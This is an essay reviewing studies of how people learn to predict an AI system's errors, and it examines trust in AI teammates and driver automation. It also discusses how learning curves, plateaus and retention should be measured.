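Someone who uses a language model for many kinds of work can't wait until it has failed at each kind to learn where it errs. She has to predict how it will do on new questions from the answers she has already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such judgments. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logical puzzles.

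For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change people's estimates for the second. This is often sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and trained a statistical model to predict when an answer would do so. For randomly chosen pairs, the model predicted an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower their expectations.

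These inferences can be badly wrong. People who saw Llama-2 (70B), an older language model, calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identical problem. Probably nothing visible in the second problem would have warned a user, so the error would look random, much like the errors that stopped workers from learning in the assembly-line game.

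Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can be less useful if people misjudge where it works. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly give the first model only arithmetic, but assume the second can do all mathematics and give it single-variable calculus too. The second model then makes more errors in practice.

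To test this, the researchers compared predicted human expectations with the answers of eight language models. They scored each expectation as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the expected probability that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. The score is the average of this quantity over pairs of questions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A user relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a higher α represents a more cautious user. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

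The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. The figures imply that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers a roughly 62% or 63% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's, which is a small gap for an estimate based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. There is stronger evidence that people would be far too confident in the wrong answers of all eight models. But they had seen only one earlier answer, and the study doesn't show how quickly seeing more would correct their overconfidence.

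In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and predicted each time whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on eight new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

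People who had seen more failures bid less. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had assumed that the tool would succeed as often as before, and had cared only about the average payoff, their bids would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents between one failure and five, rather than by 20. Participants may have doubted their ability to write good prompts, which they had to do for the new diagrams.

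The average bid was 23 cents when the failures had been on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they had been on complex ones, a difference that was not significant. People may still have noticed where the tool went wrong. Someone who had learned that it fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. To find out whether people had learned the error boundary, the researchers would need to compare bids for simple and complex diagrams within each group.

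Other studies have found that failures on easy tasks do more damage to people's opinion of an AI. According to Anthis and colleagues, Raux and Dreyfuss (2025) found that people gave lower estimates of accuracy after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites similar work by Madhavan and colleagues (2006), in which people underestimated the reliability of object detectors that failed on easy-looking images. Anthis and colleagues found a hint of this themselves, in that failures on simple diagrams had a larger effect on people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be, though not on their bids. One possible explanation for these results is that people expect an AI that fails at something easy to fail at harder things too.

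That expectation would help people learn quickly if an AI tended to err on the same things they find difficult. Where it doesn't, they would have to unlearn the expectation, and some evidence suggests they do so slowly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together even after seeing evidence against it, and that they never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. Anthis and colleagues point out that people rely on calculators without difficulty, although a calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's. It may matter more that the pattern of errors is easy to see than that it resembles a person's. If the clerk finds handwritten water-damage claims no harder than any others, checking the files that look difficult to her won't lead her to the adviser's mistakes.

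## Repeated rounds with AI teammates in games and team tasks

The insurance clerk can check each recommendation before it takes effect, but an AI teammate that flies an aircraft or answers a quiz question for the team acts before anyone can check. The person therefore has to judge in advance how good it is, what it will do next and whether to let it act. People learn to make some of these judgments faster than others.

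### Learning how good the agent is, and at what

People form a rough idea of an AI's overall ability within a few rounds. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a counterpart, which was an AI for half of them and another person for the rest. Two-thirds of the workers then saw both actual scores. The study tests prediction directly, but workers and their counterparts answered separately and never had to coordinate.

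Workers who never saw the scores rated the AI an average of 3.0 points above themselves and another person 0.8 points above themselves. Those who saw the scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but did not reach the true values. By the last set, they still rated the more accurate AI agents about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

The researchers also tested whether workers thought of the AI as having one general ability or several separate ones. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which explains a score by

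θ = a − d

Here a is the ability of whoever answers, d is the difficulty of the questions, and a higher θ means a higher expected score. In one version of the model, a worker credits the AI with the same a on every topic, and in the other, with a different a for each topic. The researchers fitted both versions to the first 12 sets and used them to predict workers' estimates on the last four. The version with separate abilities gave the workers' actual estimates a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the single ability and 8% for an even guess among the 13 possible scores. So workers distinguished between topics, though less than they should have.

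Limited evidence explains part of this. Before her last set on a topic, a worker had seen only three scores for it, and a score out of 12 depends partly on luck, so even a careful reasoner would have kept her estimates for the four topics fairly close together. But workers kept their estimates closer together for AI agents than for people, even though AI agents' and people's scores varied across topics by about the same amount. After the first four sets, workers paired with a less accurate AI lowered their estimates for every topic, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had been too low.

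Experienced quiz players had more information about their AI teammates, because they saw the agents' answers as well as their scores. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 players formed nine teams and played 24 games with 16 AI agents. Before each of four tournament rounds, every team chose two agents. At first, the teams knew only the agents' nicknames. On "bonus" questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

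When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right AI answer 27.1% of the time at the start and 75.0% by the end. Gor and colleagues interpret the rise as teams learning to tell good AI answers from bad ones. That probably explains some of it, but weaker teams may not have reached the later stages, which were knockout games, and the questions had a different theme each time. The starting figure is also well below the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random, so if it was partly bad luck, the rise overstates the learning.

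Knowledge of particular agents seems to have had little effect on these answers. One researcher watched recordings of the games and noted why teams changed their answers. The reason was agreement among the agents in 54.8% of cases, the players' own knowledge in 35.0%, and an agent's reputation in only 2.0%. Reputation probably mattered more when teams chose their agents. At the in-person tournament, teams' preference ranking of the eight available agents had a correlation of 0.76 with the points those agents earned. Online, the correlation was 0.57, which is not statistically significant with only eight agents.

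### Deciding when the agent should act

On "tossup" questions, an agent could buzz in and answer without asking its human teammates. If the answer was wrong, the team could lose points and be barred from answering that question again. Between questions, teams could mute an agent, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. Muting therefore shows what a team expected of an agent, although nobody asked the players for explicit predictions.

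Gor and colleagues compared the timing of these decisions with the best possible timing, calculated with full knowledge of the questions and what the agents would do. They found that 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, 73% came too late, and 18% came too early. The early ones came 9.8 questions too soon on average. They also report that teams muted 3.4 questions too early overall, but this doesn't fit the other figures. If 18% of decisions were 9.8 questions early and the rest were on time or late, the average can't be more than about 1.8 questions early.

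Late muting doesn't show that the players learned slowly. Suppose an agent will answer questions 3, 6 and 9 wrongly and get nothing else right. The best policy is to mute it before question 3, but the team has no reason to mute it until it has seen at least one error. A fairer benchmark would use only the outcomes the team had already seen. Despite the poor timing, eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have with their agents active throughout, and they captured 79% of the largest possible gain. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost the benefit of its agents' correct answers.

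### Predicting what the agent will do

Playing more games with an AI agent doesn't necessarily improve people's understanding of how it behaves. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020), 89 online players guessed words from one-word hints given by an agent called WordBot. After five or ten games, they rated statements about its behaviour. The researchers had worked out the right answers by analysing WordBot's design and hints. WordBot had no memory of earlier games, rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess and gave antonyms 11% of the time. The ratings of players who had completed ten games didn't differ significantly from those of players who had completed five.

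They may still have had more to learn after the fifth game. With about 45 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Ten games is also too few for most people to see some of an agent's rarer habits. WordBot gave hints with little connection to the target word in 4% of games, so about two-thirds of people playing ten games would never have seen this.

The more successful players gave more accurate answers. They were less likely to think that WordBot remembered earlier games, with an average rating of 3.6 compared with 4.4 among the less successful players. Understanding the agent may have helped them win. But the less successful players gave higher ratings to all seven statements, several of which described things WordBot couldn't do or seldom did, so they may have looked less accurate because they tended to agree with any statement. The two groups rated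 the statement about synonyms almost the same, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

In a smaller study by Gero and colleagues, 11 people talked through their thinking as they played. Their most common remarks were about moves they hadn't expected. Some people invented justifications for bad hints, while others blamed the agent for good hints they had misunderstood. Players often changed their minds about the agent when they learned the target word. If surprises drive this kind of learning, players will learn little from five more games unless something unexpected happens.

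Other cooperative games provide even less evidence about understanding. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), people played Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about them. They played two games with each partner but filled in questionnaires only after the second, so the answers can't show whether anything changed between the two. The rising scores in Overcooked may come only from practice at the game.

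### Reading about the agent or practising with it first

People can also learn about an agent before they have to work with it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people, nearly all of them experienced video-game players. Each person flew an aircraft in a simulated surveillance mission while a rule-based agent flew another. They had four minutes to find out which targets were hostile and what weapons those had. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the agent's aircraft could take more damage, so people had good reason to leave that task to the agent.

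Twenty people read a six-page description of the agent, twenty practised with it for one round, and twenty learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds. The first two groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often than the third group did, especially in the first two rounds. The third group began to do the same in the last two rounds. Preparation saved roughly two rounds, or eight minutes, of working out how to divide the task.

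Average scores differed little, at 1,287 for those who read the description, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest. Eight of the readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. Many readers then left all the weapons to the agent. This strategy protected their own aircraft and typically earned about 1,300 points, but the agent couldn't identify every weapon in time by itself, so they missed the large bonus for finishing early.

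After the fourth round, participants answered three questions about what the agent would do in particular situations. The readers got 1.85 right on average, those who had practised got 1.84, and the others got 1.50. These differences weren't statistically significant. The questions seem to have had two possible answers each, in which case guessing would get 1.5 right on average. One question asked whether the agent would prioritize a quarter of the map that had six more unidentified targets than any other. The correct answer was no, because the agent's rule required at least seven more. Fewer than half of each group got this right, including the group whose document described the rule.

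Participants had seen little of that rule in action, because in all three groups they chose the agent's search priorities themselves more than 70% of the time. Six people who hadn't practised with the agent said they were reluctant to use its automatic mode because they didn't understand it, and by avoiding it they lost the chance to learn how it worked. Those who had practised were more willing to use it, particularly in the first two rounds. The quiz came only at the end, so it can't show whether preparation had given people a better understanding in the first round, before the others had time to catch up.

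### Trust and teamwork across several sessions

All of these changes took place within a single session. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had participants attend three sessions at least 24 hours apart. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. In 12 teams, the researchers told the two participants that the third member, Alice, was an advanced AI agent. Alice was actually an experimenter who was expert at the task and used a device to disguise their voice. Another ten teams had three participants, all new to the task. Each team apparently made 135 attempts, since the maximum possible score was 2,025 rings and each attempt had 15 rings.

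Participants' trust in Alice rose significantly between the first and second sessions, and again between the second and third. In the first session, they rated Alice as less helpful and a weaker leader than other participants rated the human in the same role, but the difference had almost disappeared by the third.

Neither kind of team improved significantly over the sessions (p = 0.061 for the teams with Alice and 0.079 for the all-human teams), but both values are close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that a real improvement is quite possible. The teams with Alice passed fewer rings overall, and the difference was significant in the second and third sessions but not in the first. Qin and colleagues take this to mean that human teams benefit more from experience. Establishing that would require testing directly whether the gap grew, since a difference can become significant without changing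 much.

Nobody asked the participants to predict what Alice would do. Their trust may have risen because they learned how Alice controlled the speed, got used to working with a supposed AI, or saw that Alice was good at the job. Because Alice was played by a human, any mistakes would also be human ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a teammate they believe is an AI than of how fast they learn where a real one fails.

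Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, followed 17 teams that worked with a real AI teammate over five weeks of a university course. The analysis included 48 students. Each week, the teams discussed problems in a text chat of about ten minutes. Their teammate, Alex Ivy, was an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash language model. It joined in under certain conditions, such as when a team agreed too quickly or a member fell silent. Nine teams had the Cognitive Agent, which questioned easy agreement and raised other points of view. The other eight had the Supportive Agent, which encouraged quiet members and acknowledged contributions that others had overlooked. Neither version remembered individual students from one week to the next.

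The main analysis covers only four sessions. Nixon and colleagues left out the third because of a technical fault and the sixth because its task instructions were much longer. They also revised both versions of the agent after the first session, relaxing some limits on what it could say and changing how the software determined when it should speak, so the first session involved a somewhat different agent from the other three.

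From the first session, students used more social words in replies to the Supportive Agent than in replies to the Cognitive Agent, and the difference didn't grow, which suggests that they adapted their language to the agent within that session. But the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.095), so the study provides limited evidence that they adapted at all.

Students' ratings of the agent's helpfulness changed from week to week with its behaviour, and teams rated it higher in sessions where it wrote more. Students' trust in AI before the course did not predict their initial ratings or how those ratings changed, and there was no sign that earlier impressions carried over. In the pixel-judging experiment by Holland and Neyedli, by contrast, a good or bad start affected trust for 300 rounds. However, the two studies measured different things, and a student can find the agent helpful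 in one session without trusting it in general.

Nixon and colleagues describe the students as continually calibrating their judgments, but the study had no independent measure of how helpful the agent was. An agent that writes more may contribute more or only be more noticeable. The Supportive Agent got lower ratings in every session, which is understandable because its instructions prevented it from proposing solutions.

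Students' views of their own teamwork changed more slowly. After each session, they rated how well their team had combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the Supportive Agent rated themselves lower than the other teams did after the first session, but higher by the last (p = 0.015). Students' use of positive emotional words in their spoken reflections followed the same pattern (p = 0.017).

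The Supportive Agent may have gradually helped quieter members take part, or its teams may have bonded over an agent they found annoying. Some students called it a "yes-man", and the teams that found the agent least helpful reported the largest improvements in teamwork. The revision after the first session could also have contributed. Nixon and colleagues argue that it can't explain the difference between the two versions because they changed both in the same way. But the revision relaxed the agents' limits, which may have helped the Supportive Agent more if its original limits were stricter. The researchers also found these patterns in the same data they used to test them, and they say a new study is needed to confirm them.

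At the end of the study, most students could correctly identify which type of agent they had worked with, so they had understood its general role. How much more they knew about its behaviour is unclear, because the study didn't test whether they could predict when the agent would speak or what it would say.

### The studies compared

Only two of the seven studies had participants predict what the AI would do or how well it would perform, and those participants attended only one session.

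| Study | People and AI | Rounds and sessions | What changed | Was prediction of the AI tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* | 203 people, half of them judging an AI | 16 question sets, one session | Estimates of overall ability changed little after 4–6 sets, and estimates for each topic stayed too close together | Yes, after every set |
| Gero and colleagues | 89 people with a word-guessing agent | 5 or 10 games, one session | No significant difference in understanding between 5 and 10 games | No, only beliefs about its general behaviour |
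| *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* | Pairs of people, or a person with one of two Hanabi agents | 2 games per partner, both agents in one session | Unknown, as questionnaires came only after the second game | No |
| Bowers and colleagues | 60 people with a rule-based agent | 4 four-minute rounds, one session | Strategies differed at first and then converged | Yes, three questions at the end |
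| Gor and colleagues | 23 people and 16 AI agents | 4 tournament rounds, about two hours | Teams got better at choosing between conflicting AI answers | Only indirectly, through muting |
| Qin and colleagues | 24 people with a human posing as an AI, and 30 in all-human teams | About 135 attempts over 3 sessions | Trust rose, with no significant improvement in performance | No |
| Nixon and colleagues | 48 students in 17 teams with a language-model agent | 4 analysed sessions of about ten minutes over five weeks | Language differed from the start, helpfulness ratings varied weekly, and views of teamwork shifted slowly | No |

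## How to tell when learning has levelled off

In the trivia experiment, workers who saw the scores revised their estimates of the AI more slowly after the first few sets of questions. Slow change can mean that people have little left to learn, or that they have plenty left and will take a long time to learn it. A researcher needs some idea of the shape of the learning curve to tell which.

### Two curves for the remaining gap

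Psychologists usually describe the effect of practice with one of two formulas. Each gives the gap between a person's performance in session n and perfect performance:

power law: A + B·n^(−b)

exponential: A + B·e^(−c(n−1))

A is the part of the gap that practice never closes, and B is the size of the rest, the reducible gap, in the first session. Both curves therefore start at A + B. The rates b and c set how fast the reducible gap shrinks.

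For the insurance clerk, the gap could be the number of errors she fails to predict out of the 20 that her adviser makes in each session. Suppose she misses 15 in the first session, and 5 of those depend on information she never sees. Then A is 5 and B is 10. (A can also include false beliefs that her experience never corrects, so a person can level off while still being wrong.) With b and c both at 0.5, she would miss this many:

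| Session | Errors missed, power law | Errors missed, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 5.0 |

At session five, 45% of the reducible gap remains under the power law (5^(−0.5) = 0.447) and 14% under the exponential (e^(−2) = 0.135). In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) explain the difference by the share of the remaining reducible gap that each bit of practice closes. In the example, this share stays at 39% per session under the exponential, but under the power law it keeps shrinking, from 29% between the first two sessions to 9% between the fifth and sixth. A power-law learner would need 100 sessions to cut the reducible gap to a tenth of its original size, while an exponential learner would need six.

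The change in errors from one session to the next is a poor guide to how much learning remains. Between sessions five and six, the clerk's errors fall by 0.4 under the power law and by 0.5 under the exponential, but she still has 4.5 errors to eliminate under the power law and only 1.4 under the exponential. A supervisor who looked only at the change between sessions would think she was closer to her plateau under the power law.

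Psychologists have disagreed for decades about which curve people follow. Evans and colleagues recount that Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) averaged the participants in each of 15 experiments and found that the power law fitted better every time. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) then fitted each person separately in 17 sets of data, and the exponential did better in most cases. When Evans and colleagues reanalyzed those data and added another experiment, most tasks favoured a third curve, the delayed exponential. In the notation used here it is

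A + B·(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(c(n−1)))

where τ sets the length of a slow start, and τ = 0 gives back the ordinary exponential. With c = 1 and τ = 20, a person has closed 8% of her reducible gap by the second session, 23% by the third and 72% by the fifth. Anyone who checked on her after two sessions might decide that she had stopped learning when she had barely begun.

These experiments measured how fast people respond in tasks such as mental arithmetic and memory search. People can get steadily faster at arithmetic without discovering anything new, but the clerk has to find out which claims her adviser gets wrong. So the results don't show which curve she would follow.

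### Ten drives with adaptive cruise control

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) tried to find when learning levels off among drivers using adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. Fifteen people who had never used the system read about it in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months.

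Learning, trust and acceptance of the system all followed a power law. Beggiato and colleagues concluded that all three had stabilised at a fairly high level after the fifth drive (185 km, or three and a half hours at the wheel). None declined afterwards. According to Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) in *Trust in automated vehicles*, trust scores on the study's questionnaire had risen steeply after the first drive.

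"Stable" here can only mean nearly flat, because a power law never becomes completely flat. Where the plateau begins depends on b and on how much further change a researcher is prepared to ignore. If b were 0.5, the drivers would still have had 45% of their reducible gap at the fifth drive and 32% at the tenth, which is too much change to call a plateau. If b were 2, they would have had 4% left at the fifth drive, which most people would call a plateau. The finding that the curves followed a power law therefore doesn't by itself support the claim that they levelled off after five drives.

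The drivers' mental models of the system were also still changing, because the drivers tended to forget limitations that they had read about but never encountered on the road. A driver's trust could thus hold steady from the fifth drive to the tenth while she forgot some of the reasons for caution.

Five drives may also be too few for people who start with worse information. Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports the same on-road study and a simulator experiment in which 51 people drove a 56 km stretch of motorway three times within six weeks. A third of them had read a correct description of the cruise control, a third a description that left out its problems, and a third a description that added problems which never occurred. Trust and acceptance rose steadily in the correctly informed group and in the over-warned group,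 which started lower. In the group that had read nothing about the problems, both fell throughout and hadn't levelled off by the third drive, so the experiment can't show where they would have.

### Changes too small to detect

In a small sample, the lack of a significant difference between two sessions is not reliable evidence of a plateau, though researchers often treat it as such. Suppose 15 drivers rate their trust from 1 to 7 after the fifth drive and again after the sixth, and the changes in their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. The average change would have to be about 0.44 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. If trust was really rising by 0.3 points, the study would miss the increase roughly three times in four.

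Comparing neighbouring sessions makes this worse, because on both standard curves the improvement from one session to the next shrinks with practice. The clerk whose errors follow a power law makes 0.4 fewer errors in session six than in session five, 1.3 fewer in session ten, and 2.5 fewer in session twenty-five. A researcher who compares each session only with the next will eventually find no significant difference for almost any learner.

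### Averages that describe nobody

In a hypothetical group of 16 clerks, each misses 15 of the adviser's 20 errors until they notice that it has trouble with handwritten water-damage claims, and 5 after that. Between sessions, half of the clerks who haven't yet noticed do so. The average number of missed errors falls from 15 to 10, then to 7.5, then to about 6. These averages follow a smooth exponential curve, even though every clerk who improved did so in a single jump. If the last two clerks never notice, the average stays at about 6 and learning appears to have levelled off, although 14 clerks miss 5 errors and two still miss 15.

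Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, showed the same effect in a simulation of 50 learners over 100 blocks of six rounds. Each simulated learner jumped from guessing to nearly perfect accuracy, but at a different block, so the group's average rose gradually. People can learn this way too. In an earlier experiment by Smith's group, people sorted striped patterns into two categories using a rule they had to discover. They got 56% right before they found it and 97% afterwards, and almost all of that rise came between one block of six rounds and the next.

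Smith and Ell made the jump visible with a backward learning curve. They found the block in which each person began a long run of good scores (at least five right out of six) and lined everyone up at that block before averaging. This method can exaggerate a jump, because any good block just before the run would have counted as part of it. The blocks before the run therefore look worse than they should, and those after it look better. Smith and Ell checked for this with simulated learners whose true accuracy they knew, and found almost no distortion at the levels people had shown. A bigger problem for the clerks is that anyone who never has a long run of good scores can't be lined up with the others and drops out of the curve.

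Players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game also had to discover a rule, so individuals may have improved in similar jumps even though the averages improved gradually. The one player whose record Bansal and colleagues published seems to have learned in a few distinct steps.

Some learners improve gradually rather than in jumps. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) argued that the gradual curves in many animal experiments come from averaging animals that each changed abruptly. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion and fitted a separate curve to each rat's responses. Many rats began to respond late, but their responding then increased fairly gradually. People also vary. In *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing*, four of eight climbers improved continuously, two or perhaps three improved suddenly, and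 one didn't improve at all.

Averages can mislead even when everyone learns smoothly. Suppose two clerks both follow an exponential, one closing 63% of her remaining reducible gap each session and the other 10%. Their average gap shrinks by 36% between the first and second sessions but by only 11% between the fifth and sixth. Each clerk is still closing the same share of her gap, but the fast one has almost none left, so the later improvement comes almost entirely from the slow one. Evans and colleagues give this as the reason averaged data favoured the power law for so long. A power law in the average of 15 drivers wouldn't show that any one of them had followed it.

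Fitting a curve to each person's data separately avoids the problem. *Flow Experiences During Visuomotor Skill Acquisition* (Cowley, Palomäki and colleagues, 2019) did this for nine people who played a steering game 40 times over eight sessions, and reports that a power law fitted well. That makes it plausible that some individuals' learning does follow a power law, though another curve might fit equally well.

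### New kinds of case

Even when every individual has levelled off, they have done so only for the kinds of case they have met. Suppose the clerk has levelled off, and then her company begins to insure boats. If the adviser is bad at boat claims, she will miss its errors until she has seen a few of them, and her curve will turn upwards again even though neither she nor the adviser has got any worse.

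Drivers who already use adaptive cruise control can still learn from a situation that is new to them. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, exposed users of the system to a failure, and the users' mental models became more accurate afterwards. Their reactions to the failure depended on their mental models, not on how much they trusted the system, so a trust score that had levelled off would have been little help in predicting those reactions.

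Beggiato's simulator experiment shows the same kind of learning in drivers' behaviour. While the car controlled its speed, drivers worked on a visual task that they could put aside when they expected trouble. Drivers who had been correctly informed about the system's limits did less of the task in situations the system might not handle. Drivers who knew nothing of these limits began to cut back on the task only after they had met each situation once. A driver could have covered many kilometres of easy motorway without learning when to do this.

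For this reason, Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure experience by how many different situations a driver has met, not by hours or kilometres. By that standard, ten drives on one route may give a driver less experience than ten drives on different roads, although the drivers in the on-road study did encounter a range of bends, speeds and weather.

A long run without surprises gives only limited reassurance. If an unfamiliar kind of claim makes up 1% of the clerk's work, there is about a 5% chance that she will handle 300 claims without seeing one. So after 300 claims without a surprise, she can't confidently rule out a rate of 1%, which would be 200 claims a year in an office that handles 20,000.

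A plateau can also end when someone finds a better way of working. Evans and colleagues note that psychologists have known since the 1890s that learners can improve little for long stretches and then improve again. Such stretches tend to disappear when learners can rest and when their instructions give them the best strategy from the start. A clerk who has stopped improving might start improving again if a colleague suggested looking at the handwriting.

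### A defensible test

Before seeing the results, a researcher who wants to claim a plateau should decide how large a change would matter. The cost of mistakes is a sensible basis for that decision. In the assembly-line game, catching one more of Marvin's errors in 100 rounds saves a player 16 cents, or 5% of the $3.20 that perfect knowledge would earn. For the clerk, the researcher might decide that a change of less than one error in 20 is too small to matter.

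In an equivalence test, the researcher then assumes that the change is large enough to matter unless the data rule this out. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average change and accepts the plateau only if the whole interval falls within the chosen limit in both directions. Suppose the 15 drivers' trust rises by 0.2 points on average, and the smallest change that matters is 0.5. The interval runs from −0.16 to 0.56. Because it includes both zero and values above 0.5, the study has shown neither that trust changed nor that it was stable. With an average rise of 0.1, the interval would run from −0.26 to 0.46, and the researcher could accept the plateau.

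The sessions compared should span the period the claim is meant to cover. If an employer wants to know whether training can stop after session five, she will learn very little from comparing sessions five and six.

This test needs more people than most studies have had. A clerk who can predict about 13 of 20 errors will vary by about two from session to session by chance alone. If the group's average hasn't really changed, a researcher would need about 80 clerks to have an 80% chance of confirming that it has changed by less than one error. The on-road study had 15 drivers, and the spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues had 24 people working with the supposed AI. Showing with the same precision that a single clerk has levelled off is harder still. Even if her score stayed exactly the same, she would have to face about 500 of the adviser's errors, spread over 2,500 claims, at each of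 the two points.

Researchers still need the individual curves, because the average can't show whether everyone has levelled off or some people never learned. Evans and colleagues use hierarchical models, which estimate everyone's curves together, so each person's data help to estimate the others' curves without reducing them all to one average. Software from MIT estimates a single learner's curve with 95% bounds. It also identifies the first trial after which researchers can be 95% sure that the learner will do better than chance for the rest of the experiment. That trial marks a point where learning has clearly begun, but a researcher could define the start of a plateau in the same way, as the first session after which any remaining change is almost certainly too small to matter.

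The analysis should also treat each session separately. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a conventional average for 20 people, calculated across the breaks between sessions, produced a smooth curve that hid their effects. A clerk whose performance drops over each weekend and recovers each Monday could look level on such a curve.

Finally, the researcher should hold back some kinds of case until the end, and ask for a prediction before revealing each outcome. Some should fit a pattern the clerk has had a chance to learn, such as handwritten water-damage claims from a town she has never dealt with. If she predicts the AI's errors on these as well as on familiar cases, she has learned something more general than a list of past mistakes. Others, like the boat claims, should involve weaknesses she has had no chance to discover. Her score on those shows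 how badly she might do when her work changes.

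## What people keep and lose between sessions

On Friday afternoon, the insurance clerk has a fair idea of which claims her AI adviser gets wrong. She might next use it on Monday or after a month's leave. If by then she has forgotten most of what she knew, ten sessions will teach her little more than one did.

### Measuring retention

A researcher can measure the loss by testing her at the end of one session and again before the next begins, and can then see how quickly she makes it up. A common summary is the share of her original gain that survives the gap:

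retention = (start of next session − before learning) / (end of session − before learning)

Suppose the clerk can predict 5 of the adviser's 20 errors before the first session, 13 at the end of it and 11 at the start of the second. She gained 8 and kept 6 of them, so her retention is 75%. Dividing 11 by 13 would give 85%, but that would count the 5 errors she could predict before she had any experience with the adviser.

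The clerk can do badly on the first test after a gap and still relearn quickly. If she needed 100 claims to get from 5 to 13 in the first session but only 20 to get back to 13 in the second, she relearned with 80% fewer claims. Psychologists call this reduction "savings". Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, draw on a theory that would explain large savings after a poor first test. According to the theory, people keep what they have learned but lose access to it when they don't use it, because other memories compete with it. If that theory is right, a poor score on Monday morning overstates how much the clerk has lost.

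The Monday test takes about 100 claims to produce 20 errors. The researcher has to withhold the outcomes until the end, because the clerk will relearn during the test if she sees them as she goes. The researcher also has to count false alarms. If the clerk came back from leave remembering nothing and predicted failure on half of all claims at random, she would still catch about 10 of the 20 errors, but she would also doubt about 40 of the 80 good recommendations. One clerk's score can easily vary by two errors, so the researcher needs the average of many clerks.

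*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* applies the retention ratio to people learning to stitch under a microscope. After a year they had kept 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in rated quality. The figure for errors is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 92%. It also combines errors that changed differently. The novices dropped the needle far more often than at the end of training (a median of 10 times, up from 2), but they needlessly pierced the practice tube about as often as before. Training had produced no significant gain on two measures of how regular the stitches were, so the researchers could not sensibly calculate retention for them. When a score barely changes during training, a small change afterwards can reduce retention to 0% even though little was learned.

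### Trust before and after five drives

The most detailed record of what happens between sessions with an automated partner comes from studies of drivers' trust. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi and colleagues, June 2026) reports two studies in which people drove a simulated city commute five times. The car steered and controlled its speed, and the driver had to supervise. Each drive lasted 25 minutes, with one or two days between drives. The researchers chose that gap because they believed most forgetting happens within about 30 hours. Their results therefore cover the steep early loss but not what remains after a month.

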